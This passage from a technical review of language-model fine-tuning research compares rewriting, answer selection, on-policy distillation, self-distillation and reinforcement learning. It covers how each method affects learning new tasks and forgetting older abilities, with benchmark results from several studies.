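Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, found a less favourable trade-off when they reran both rewriting methods, apparently without the reweighting. Three models with one to seven billion parameters learned more mathematics from the original solutions than from either kind of rewrite, but they also forgot more. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual procedure is flawed because a model given a reference solution and a rewriting instruction writes differently than it would from the question alone,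 which is all its prompt contains when it trains on the rewrite.

Their remedy is a rewriting agent, a copy of the student that learns to rewrite through reinforcement learning. A rewrite earns nothing unless its final answer is right and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges its reasoning valid. It then earns more if the original student, shown only the question, finds it probable, and if it differs in meaning from other valid rewrites. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are averages over several tests:

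| Training text | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| Original solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| Rewrites by the method of Yang and colleagues | 19.8 | 40.3 |
| Rewrites by the method of Zhao and colleagues | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Rewrites by the agent | 21.1 | 43.2 |

When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for probable wording, the general score fell to 39.4, slightly below the other two rewriting methods. This is good evidence that familiar wording protects older abilities, because the requirements for correctness stayed the same. The comparison with the other rewriting methods is harder to interpret, because about 75% of the agent's rewrites passed the checks, against 66% or 67% of theirs, so fewer original solutions remained in its training set. Also, no one has compared the AI judge's verdicts on reasoning with human verdicts.

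The agent learned to rewrite answers in mathematics, and the skill carried over to medicine. A student trained on its rewritten answers to medical exam questions scored 63.9% on a medical test and 43.2 on the general score, compared with 64.8% and 35.6 when trained on the original answers. Training the agent took about 38 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning the student took about six.

### Familiar solutions with wrong answers

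In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of familiarity and correctness. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and they selected one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. They then trained smaller models on the correct model solutions, the wrong ones or human solutions. With 594 GSM8K examples of each kind, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% on correct model solutions and 40% on model solutions with wrong answers. On MATH the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%.

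A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct reasoning. In a sample of ten such solutions by the 27B model, Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with the right answer, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model counted the ways to choose four courses from a list, confused the cases, and still arrived at the correct total of nine.

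They also had the 27B model write thoroughly bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH fell from 23% with no bad solutions to 18% when a quarter were bad, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. Its initial training loss, a rough measure of how unfamiliar the text was, was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture and 0.86 for the human solutions. The more familiar model solutions therefore beat the human ones only while most of their reasoning was sound. Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach an exact target, where students scored 36% after training on correct model solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

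The 27B model paraphrased the human MATH solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no detail, so that only the wording would change. Gemma-2-2B improved from 17% to 20%, and the larger Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, more than it gained from the 27B model's own correct solutions. The smaller gain is 15 problems on a 500-problem test, which chance could explain, especially since each figure is the best score at any point in training. Chance is a less likely explanation for the seven-point gain. But paraphrasing lowered perplexity by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, so familiarity, as measured by perplexity, is a weak explanation for either result.

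### Choosing among existing answers

When several good answers to the same question already exist, a trainer can choose among them instead of rewriting one. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) describes GRAPE, a method that collects answers from several models and keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. On tests of programming and mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% after training on the answers that fitted it best and 38.8% after training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 56.7% and 42.9%. In a second experiment, with a broader mix of instructions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9% with the best-fitting answers, 32.8% with random ones and 30.8% with the worst-fitting.

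Different models may also solve a problem by different methods, so fit covers more than wording. In a smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the candidate answers, ten for each question. Mistral-7B won 33.1% of its comparisons in a helpfulness test after training on the best-fitting answers, and 24.3% after training on a published set of answers from Qwen2.5-72B. When corrected for answer length, the figures were 28.1% and 25.8%, so length accounted for much of the difference.

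Training a student on data that fits it as closely as possible can also hurt its performance. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of each student, had that copy write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy on them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4% this way and 36.8% with the original training set. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) follow up the earlier work on Mistral in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* and explain why perplexity can mislead. Repetitive or step-by-step text often has low perplexity even when the student would rarely answer that way by itself. They therefore measure a candidate answer's perplexity after showing the student one of its own answers to another question. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 62.7% after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training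 on Claude's direct ones. Ordinary perplexity favoured Claude's answers, but the new measure ranked the two sets correctly. Across a wide range of tasks, however, choosing answers with this measure beat the best single way of writing them by only 0.66 points on average.

A poor match between teacher and student can do far more damage than that. Motif Technologies' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that one version of the company's model scored 51.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Adding reasoning written by seed-oss-36b, an open model, raised the score to 63.7%, while adding reasoning by the larger gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9%. The developers suspect that the larger teacher's reasoning was too complex for the student, though the two teachers' reasoning may differ in more than wording. Both teachers are language models, so text from one model does not automatically suit another.

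### How far the results extend

The human text in most of these comparisons is a poor example of expert teaching. The GSM8K solutions are terse, like the one to the letter problem. The ECQA explanations average 74 tokens, and their perplexity for Mistral was 51, against about 6 for GPT-4's answers. This text is correct, but the people who wrote it were labelling a data set. None of these experiments tests patient, well-edited explanations by a good teacher, so the results apply more to benchmark annotations than to human writing in general.

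Model-written text may also be familiar to students because they have already trained on similar text. Mistral-7B and Llama 2 chat had both been instruction-tuned, and Ren and colleagues suggest that models' training data overlaps. *Shape of Thought* avoids part of this problem by using models without instruction tuning, but its teacher comes from the same family as two of its students. If earlier training explains the familiarity, careful human explanations might be more familiar to a model trained mostly on them.

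Most of the students are also small and date from 2023 or 2024. The follow-up study suggests that wording matters less where a model has little left to learn. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 33.9% and 45.7% on API-Bank, a test of using software tools, depending on the choice of training answers. On GSM8K and MATH algebra, the best and worst choices differed by less than two points. That figure is presumably also for Qwen, since Mistral's GSM8K scores differ by more. In general, the choice mattered little where going from 100 to 1,000 examples barely raised the score. The experiments therefore don't show how large the effect is for today's strongest models. Measuring that would require tests on tasks those models still do poorly on.

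### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran nearly the opposite experiment. They varied the facts in the training data, while the style hardly changed because the answers were short, mostly names. They first asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question many times. It got the founder of Science of Mind right every time, the capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) right sometimes, and the county where Benedict is located (Hubbard County) right never. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts that the model never got right.

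The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had memorised them all and answered other questions less accurately.

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
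| Always answered correctly before training | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Never answered correctly | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Training on facts that the model only sometimes recalled gave higher accuracy than training on the most familiar facts, mainly because it helped the model answer other questions of the same kind.

Later studies looked at how the damage spreads. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews work by Kang and colleagues, who found that when a model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. The 2025 study separates kinds of knowledge and kinds of task, which earlier experiments tended to mix.

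Perplexity can't be used to tell an unfamiliar fact from unfamiliar wording, because the model gives low probability to both unknown names and odd phrases. Rewriting an answer removes only the odd wording, whereas selecting answers for low perplexity may also remove unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that losing those facts does no harm when the aim is to help a model use what it already knows, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to teach the model something new.

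## Experiments that change who generates the training text

In on-policy methods, the student generates text throughout training and learns from a teacher's or grader's feedback on it. Compared with SFT on fixed answers, this usually preserves more of the student's older abilities and often improves performance on the new task. But most comparisons change the teaching signal along with the source of the text, and no single experiment separates the two effects.

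### How on-policy distillation works

The student receives a prompt and samples an answer. The teacher processes the same prompt and answer, and computes the probability it would have given each token. Training makes a token less likely where the teacher's probability is lower than the student's, and more likely where it is higher. The updated student then writes the next answer. With *q* for the student's probabilities and *p* for the teacher's, the loss on a prompt *x* is

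$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{q(y_t\mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}{p(y_t\mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}\right]$$

This is the reverse KL divergence over whole answers. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token adds log 10, about 2.3, to the loss. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the token subtracts 0.47. Thinking Machines simplifies the update by scoring each token only on its own term, ignoring the later mistakes it leads to. Because the teacher doesn't generate any text, it can score an answer, even an unfinished one, in a single pass.

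In one example, a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. A much larger Qwen model, acting as teacher, heavily penalised the tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

For their main test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a stronger model's answers to 400,000 reasoning prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. They estimated that supervised fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, using 9 to 30 times as much compute. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and the two stages also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the answers for fine-tuning, while a Qwen3 model scored the student's own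 answers during distillation.

The SFT stage was still useful because a loss that covers only sampled tokens can't directly teach the student an approach it never samples. SFT can introduce a new approach, which on-policy distillation can then make more likely.

### SDFT: a demonstration in the teacher's prompt

On-policy distillation normally needs a better model as teacher. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), uses the student itself with an expert's demonstration in its prompt. That prompt presents the demonstration as an example response and ends: "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process". If *c* is the demonstration, the objective is to minimise

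$$L(\theta) = D\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

At each position in the student's answer, training compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so it can raise the probability of a better next token that the student did not sample.

The objective also has an interpretation as reinforcement learning with an unstated reward. Suppose a trainer wants to maximise a reward *r* without moving far from the current model *q_k*, and a constant β sets the price of moving. The best next model is known to be

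$$q^*(y\mid x) \propto q_k(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Solving for the reward gives β times the log of *q*\*/*q_k*, plus a constant. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt already behaves like *q*\*. After dropping the constants, they get

$$r(x,y,c) = \log p(y\mid x,c) - \log q_k(y\mid x)$$

An answer's reward measures how much the demonstration raises its probability. If the demonstration raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the token's reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is about −1.4. Maximising this reward gives the same expected update as minimising the reverse KL divergence. The reward comes from the example's effect on the model's probabilities, so the expert doesn't need to specify one.

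The assumption requires a teacher that does the task well while staying close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both requirements on ToolAlpaca, where the model must turn a user's request into the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the items on its own and 100% as the teacher, when it was shown demonstrations. The teacher could have reached 100% by copying the call in each demonstration, but the researchers read 50 of its reasoning traces and found all of them valid. Showing the model a demonstration also moved it about half as far from the base model as SFT on the demonstrations did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats against 1.26.

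The method as implemented differs from its derivation in two ways. First, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, moving 1% to 5% of the way towards them after each update. A frozen teacher gave stable training but lower scores, and using the current student as the teacher made training diverge. Second, Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL worked best in practice, although the reward interpretation depends on reverse KL. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the released code computed reverse KL, and they changed it for their own tests. It is therefore unclear which direction produced Shenfeld and colleagues' published results.

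### Results and limits of SDFT

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on three skills. They measured its existing abilities by its average score on six general tests, which was 65.5 before training.

| New skill | Before training | After SFT | After SDFT | Older abilities after SFT | Older abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4 | 64.5 |
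| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2 | 65.4 |

More than half of the decline after SFT on chemistry came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as using a required format. The IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with SFT and to 66.8 with SDFT. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT, learning each new skill weakened the previous one.

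Training can raise accuracy only by making a model more likely to give answers that were already probable. Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct, helps detect this because such a model gains little from extra attempts. SDFT kept its advantage over both SFT and the untrained model up to 128 attempts.

In the test on natural disasters of 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct after SDFT and 80% after SFT, a smaller gap than on the indirect questions. SDFT's score depended heavily on the teacher's privileged context, which normally included both a Wikipedia article and a worked answer. When the teacher saw only the article, the score on direct questions fell to 75%, below that of SFT on the question-answer pairs, so on-policy sampling did not make up for the less informative teacher.

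SDFT also helped a model that already reasoned at length. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical demonstrations that had no written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% after SDFT but fell to 23.5% after SFT. Its average answer shrank from 4,612 tokens to 4,180 after SDFT and to 3,273 after SFT. SDFT's advantage here depends on the missing reasoning as much as on unfamiliar wording, because the demonstrations taught the SFT model to skip its reasoning, while the SDFT teacher could read a short answer and still reason in the model's usual way.

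The "expert" in some of these tests was another model. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations, and GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers about disasters. On those tasks, SDFT outperformed SFT that used another model's text, so the results don't show how it would compare with SFT on a good human teacher's explanations.

The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, which tends to improve with size. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but four points higher with seven billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using it to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already reason that way, because the teacher stays close to the model's existing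 habits.

Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had been given a text, even though the students had not. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens suppressed these phrases, but Shenfeld and colleagues regard this as a workaround.

Later tests make the advantage in retention look less dependable. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) repeats the chemistry experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Two off-policy methods each lowered the model's scores on older tests by about 6.6 points, and on-policy self-distillation lowered them by 4.47. The gap was therefore about 2 points, compared with 11 in the original study. A method that mixed teacher and student sampling lowered scores by only 1.38 points. Qwen3-4B lost very little under any method, possibly because its developers had already trained it heavily for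 such tests. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which examines whether self-distillation shares the retention benefits of reinforcement learning, calls self-distillation's training signal "powerful yet fragile".

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Researchers can test on-policy sampling without a teacher by using reinforcement learning (RL) with a right-or-wrong grade. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. For RL they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. As new-task accuracy rose, RL left older abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT increasingly damaged them.

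One possible explanation for why a model's own phrasings can outperform expert demonstrations is that training on them changes the model less. Suppose a model answers a prompt with correct solution A half the time, correct solution B a tenth of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. A and B could be the same solution in two phrasings. If training keeps only the model's correct samples, the new proportions are 5/6 for A and 1/6 for B. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is log(1/0.6), about 0.51. Learning from a demonstrator who always writes B also makes the model right every time, but the divergence is log 10, about 2.3.

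The paper's theorem generalises this example. If π₀ is the starting model, Π the set of models that training can reach, and *P*\* the set of models that always earn the reward, then RL by policy gradient converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Of all the reachable models that solve the task perfectly, RL finds the one closest to the starting model. The proof treats each update as two projections. Keeping the correct samples gives the perfect distribution nearest to the current model, and training then moves the model towards that distribution. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, an all-or-nothing reward, a reachable perfect solution, and a mathematically convenient family of models that neural networks don't generally form. The theorem therefore explains a tendency in real training but doesn't guarantee the result. By itself, it also doesn't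 establish anything about forgetting, because a model could stay close to the starting model on the new task and still change elsewhere.

To test what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured forgetting on the clothing images. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different solutions were equally accurate. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the digit task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Changes in the weights or internal activations predicted it less well, with an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with a lower R² of 0.71.

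The best predictor was the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original, averaged over the original's outputs. The theorem instead uses the average over the fine-tuned model's outputs, which predicted almost as well in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.93.

Another test on the digits shows that sampling isn't essential if the data already lies close to the model. Of all the perfectly accurate sets of labels, the researchers calculated the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original network. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. Sampling from the current model is a practical way to find a nearby solution when nobody can calculate one.

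Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested how fresh the samples need to be. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions from the test MMLU, or solve Countdown puzzles. They kept only correct answers for SFT, and measured the average loss on other tests, including safety tests. The losses for Llama-3.2-1B were:

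| Training text | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from Llama-3.3-70B | 26.2 points | 28.9 points | 24.2 points |
| The model's own answers, saved before training | 6.9 points | 34.6 points | 25.3 points |
| Fresh samples during RL | 1.6 points | 0.3 points | −0.6 points |

Training on its own answers protected the model from forgetting when it learned to follow instructions. On the other two tasks, its own answers caused slightly more forgetting than a larger model's answers did. Wording that was familiar at the start of training was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues then tested Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge, sampling new correct answers before each pass through the prompts. This reached about the same new-task accuracy as SFT, or higher, with little or no forgetting.

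Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a saved set of its own unfiltered samples, and the model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. Training on such samples leaves a model unchanged on average, but any finite set has accidental features, and learning them moves the model away from its original state.

Chen and colleagues also challenge KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on general knowledge, using its own saved answers led to a smaller KL divergence than using the larger model's (39 against 48), but to more forgetting. They estimated the divergences from only 100 examples. Pooling different tasks can also weaken a correlation, but this exception occurs within a single task. Low divergence seems to help, but it doesn't determine how much a model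 forgets.

The paper's explanation is again the direction of the KL divergence. It represents a model as a probability curve with one hump for old abilities and another for the new task. Minimizing forward KL, as SFT does, first stretches the new hump and then takes probability from the old one to cover the target. Minimizing reverse KL can slide the new hump towards the target and leave the old one almost unchanged. This works only if the two humps can move separately. In a simulation with a single hump, reverse KL lost slightly more of the old abilities than forward KL, and even with two humps it caused forgetting when the new target was far away.

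*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar two-hump model to SDFT. In that model, the demonstration changes the teacher's probability of old behaviour, so a student that matches its teacher can lose old behaviour even though it trains only on its own samples.

### The teacher and the sampling

The training methods differ along two lines: who writes the text, and what signal each token receives.

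| | Correct token or final grade | Teacher's probabilities for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Text fixed before training | SFT | Offline distillation |
| Student's current samples | RL from a grade | SDFT and other on-policy distillation |

The table's rows differ in how the training text is sampled, and its columns differ in the training signal. Comparing them suggests that retention of earlier abilities depends mainly on sampling, while a good teacher contributes more to learning the new task.

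Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal ran the clearest test of whether sampling from the current model preserves older abilities, using chemistry questions. RL also differs from SFT by pushing down wrong answers, so they tried an RL method that trained only on correct answers freshly sampled from the model. It preserved older abilities about as well as GRPO. An off-policy method that did push down wrong answers lost about as much of the older abilities as SFT. No teacher scored individual tokens in any of these runs, so a teacher can't explain the retention.

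Chen and colleagues found similar results. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, usually reduced how much models learned without causing much forgetting. Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points on Countdown with GRPO but only 7.5 with REINFORCE. Neither algorithm lowered its scores on other tests, so fresh sampling protected it from forgetting even when it learned little.

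A teacher can add a great deal once the text is already on-policy. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which replaces SDFT's demonstration with feedback on the model's own attempt. In one example, a model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback told it not to include *n*. The same model then rescored its original answer with this feedback in its prompt. The scores changed mainly around the mistake. For an answer *y* and feedback *f*, SDPO minimises

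$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

and treats the second distribution, the teacher's, as fixed during the update. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, and learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. SDPO can give each token different credit, and feedback such as an error message can help even before any attempt succeeds.

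On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the grader returned only right or wrong, the researchers showed the teacher one of the model's own successful attempts instead. Across two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better on biology with both. The model wrote all the solutions in these runs, so only the questions and grades came from outside. SDPO also needed stabilising changes, including a slowly changing teacher and a symmetric alternative to KL divergence.

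Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics with RL, then used the trained model to teach the version it had started from. On-policy distillation recovered the teacher's performance in under ten steps, where RL had taken 70. Most of the RL steps went to finding the better strategy, which the student could then copy quickly from the teacher.

A teacher can also restore lost abilities. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and its own chat answers. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts, after which IFEval recovered to 83% and the document score rose to 41%. Shenfeld and colleagues added a similar repair stage after SFT, but it recovered only part of the lost ability. In the chemistry experiment, the average score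 on older abilities rose from 53.4 to 60.2, still below SDFT's 64.5.

To test the effect of sampling while keeping the same kind of teacher, Shenfeld and colleagues had a model that had seen demonstrations write the training answers for the tool-use task. One student learned from this text by SFT, and another learned to match the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of it. Both beat ordinary SFT but scored below SDFT, which suggests that on-policy sampling can improve performance on the new task too. However, the comparison covers only one task, and a fixed set of text doesn't reflect a teacher's improvement during training. Freezing the teacher had lowered scores even with on-policy sampling, so some of the gap between these students and SDFT may come from the teacher rather than the sampling.

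Zhu and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping SDFT's teacher but removing the student's samples. In their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), the teacher is given the reference answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer. The text is as off-policy as in SFT, but the target also gives some probability to alternatives such as "mass" for "weight". Where the teacher was uncertain, it gave the reference token an average probability of 0.55. The student gave that token 0.94 after SFT and 0.86 after GCD. Spreading a little probability evenly over the vocabulary didn't produce the same gain, so the gain depended on which alternatives received probability.

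The experiments compared the methods on tool use and three sets of science questions, and separately on news too recent for the models to have known.

| Model | Skills, average: SFT | SDFT | GCD | News: SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.9% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 36.8% | 10.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.9% | 63.5% | 73.6% | 35.5% | 7.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.5% | 41.4% | 71.1% | 48.3% | 5.8% | 45.8% |
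| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71.2% | 69.0% | 72.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

GCD's results show that a self-teacher can improve learning without on-policy sampling. After training on tool use, GCD's average on general tests of older abilities was only 0.04 to 0.8 points above SFT's. SDFT retained two to three points more than SFT with three of the four models, but one of those, Llama, was worse at tool use than before training. With Qwen3-8B-Base, SDFT retained less than SFT because its IFEval score fell to 17%.

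These results also revise the explanation for SDFT's instability. SDFT fails when the teacher copies every change in the student, which Shenfeld and colleagues had blamed on a feedback loop in on-policy sampling. But when Zhu and colleagues used such a teacher with GCD, accuracy on tool use fell to zero even though the student generated none of the training text. At least part of the instability therefore comes from training the student to match a target that changes with it.

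The poor SDFT scores in the table aren't enough to conclude that the method is weaker than SFT. Two of the models have three to four billion parameters, a size at which SDFT had already struggled, and one of them had no instruction tuning. Zhu and colleagues varied SDFT's learning rate on the news task without closing the gap. On the other tasks, they mostly used the same settings for all three methods, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had tuned each method separately.

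The news results conflict most sharply with the 89% that SDFT reached on natural disasters, but the student had very different help in the two studies. Shenfeld and colleagues used a data set about five times as long as the source articles and showed the teacher both an article and a worked answer. The news set had 400 short question-answer pairs. If the student hasn't learned a fact, the text it samples usually contains the wrong name. The teacher can favour the right name at the point where the error begins, but every later token continues the wrong answer. GCD avoids this because its text always contains the right name, but it still reached only 11% on the news questions with reverse KL, against 38% with forward KL. Sampling is therefore not the only obstacle to learning a new fact.

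## Comparisons that outside demonstrations win

On-policy training corrects or reinforces what the student writes, so it helps little when the student never produces the right kind of answer. In those cases, training on text from a better source can outperform it. The clearest examples come from difficult mathematics, but the better source is usually a stronger model, so they provide little evidence about demonstrations from human experts.

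### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

In an early example, DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, a large reasoning model, compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Supervised fine-tuning on R1's solutions gave better results in mathematics and programming than reinforcement learning on the Qwen model's own attempts. R1 had developed its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, so the larger model found the strategies through on-policy training and the smaller one learned them through fine-tuning. The comparison shows the value of a stronger source, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because R1's solutions also contained better reasoning.

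*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that adds a stronger model's reasoning to on-policy training. Like GRPO, LUFFY compares solutions within a group, weighting each by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. In the setting that *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced, a group has seven solutions by the student and one by the stronger model, the expert. If all seven of the student's solutions fail and the expert's earns a reward of 1, the expert's solution gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If six of the seven succeed, every correct solution gets 0.38, including the expert's. The student therefore imitates the expert mainly on problems the student can't yet solve.

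Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.9% on six competition-level mathematics tests after SFT, 30.0% after on-policy reinforcement learning and 38.0% after LUFFY. Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at mathematics, scored 9.6% after on-policy reinforcement learning and 13.2% after LUFFY.

Adding expert solutions was not enough to produce these gains. In a test of the method's parts, plain mixing averaged 44.4%, slightly below the 45.5% for on-policy reinforcement learning. LUFFY also changes how much each expert token counts. Under plain mixing, a token's weight is proportional to the probability *u* that the student gives it, so training almost ignores the tokens that the student finds most surprising. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, gives LUFFY's replacement for *u* and the weight that follows from it:

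$$f(u)=\frac{u}{u+0.1}, \qquad u f'(u)=\frac{0.1u}{(u+0.1)^2}$$

The weight of a token with a probability of 0.01 rises from 0.01 to about 0.08, while the weight of one with a probability of 0.9 falls from 0.9 to 0.09, so the two now count about equally. Most of the improbable tokens in the earlier ten-token example were matters of style, but they can be the content of the demonstration when the expert uses a method that the student doesn't know.

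However, a stronger teacher is not always a better source. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students did not consistently benefit from long reasoning, and learned more from shorter reasoning by smaller teachers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this "learnability gap", recommends choosing a teacher to suit the student's current ability. SDFT, which uses self-distillation, also did poorly with small students, so an ability can be too far beyond a student for either kind of text to teach it well.

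### When a self-teacher damages reasoning

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues proposed on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct solution to the problem. Several 2026 studies found that this can make a model worse at mathematics.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, examined a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from R1's text. They chose 100 problems that it solved 12.5% to 50% of the time, then compared its answers with and without a full solution in the prompt. Without the solution, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 uses of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". With the solution, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words, and accuracy rose from 30% to 98%.

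They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers of one kind or the other.

| Training text | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Its answers without the solution in the prompt | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Its answers with the solution in the prompt | 20.2% | 65.5% |

The model wrote both training sets, and every final answer was correct. But a model that is given the solution can reach it without expressing doubt, trying alternatives or checking its work. Training on its answers taught the student to reason confidently without the solution that had justified the confidence. A model's own text can therefore be a poor demonstration even of an ability the model already has.

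On-policy sampling did not remove the problem. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model on a broad set of mathematics problems, GRPO raised its AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt, cut the score by about 40%. Showing the teacher only the short final write-up reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by running GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than with SDPO. This suggests that suppressing doubt is at least part of the cause. The penalty may have missed other ways of expressing doubt.

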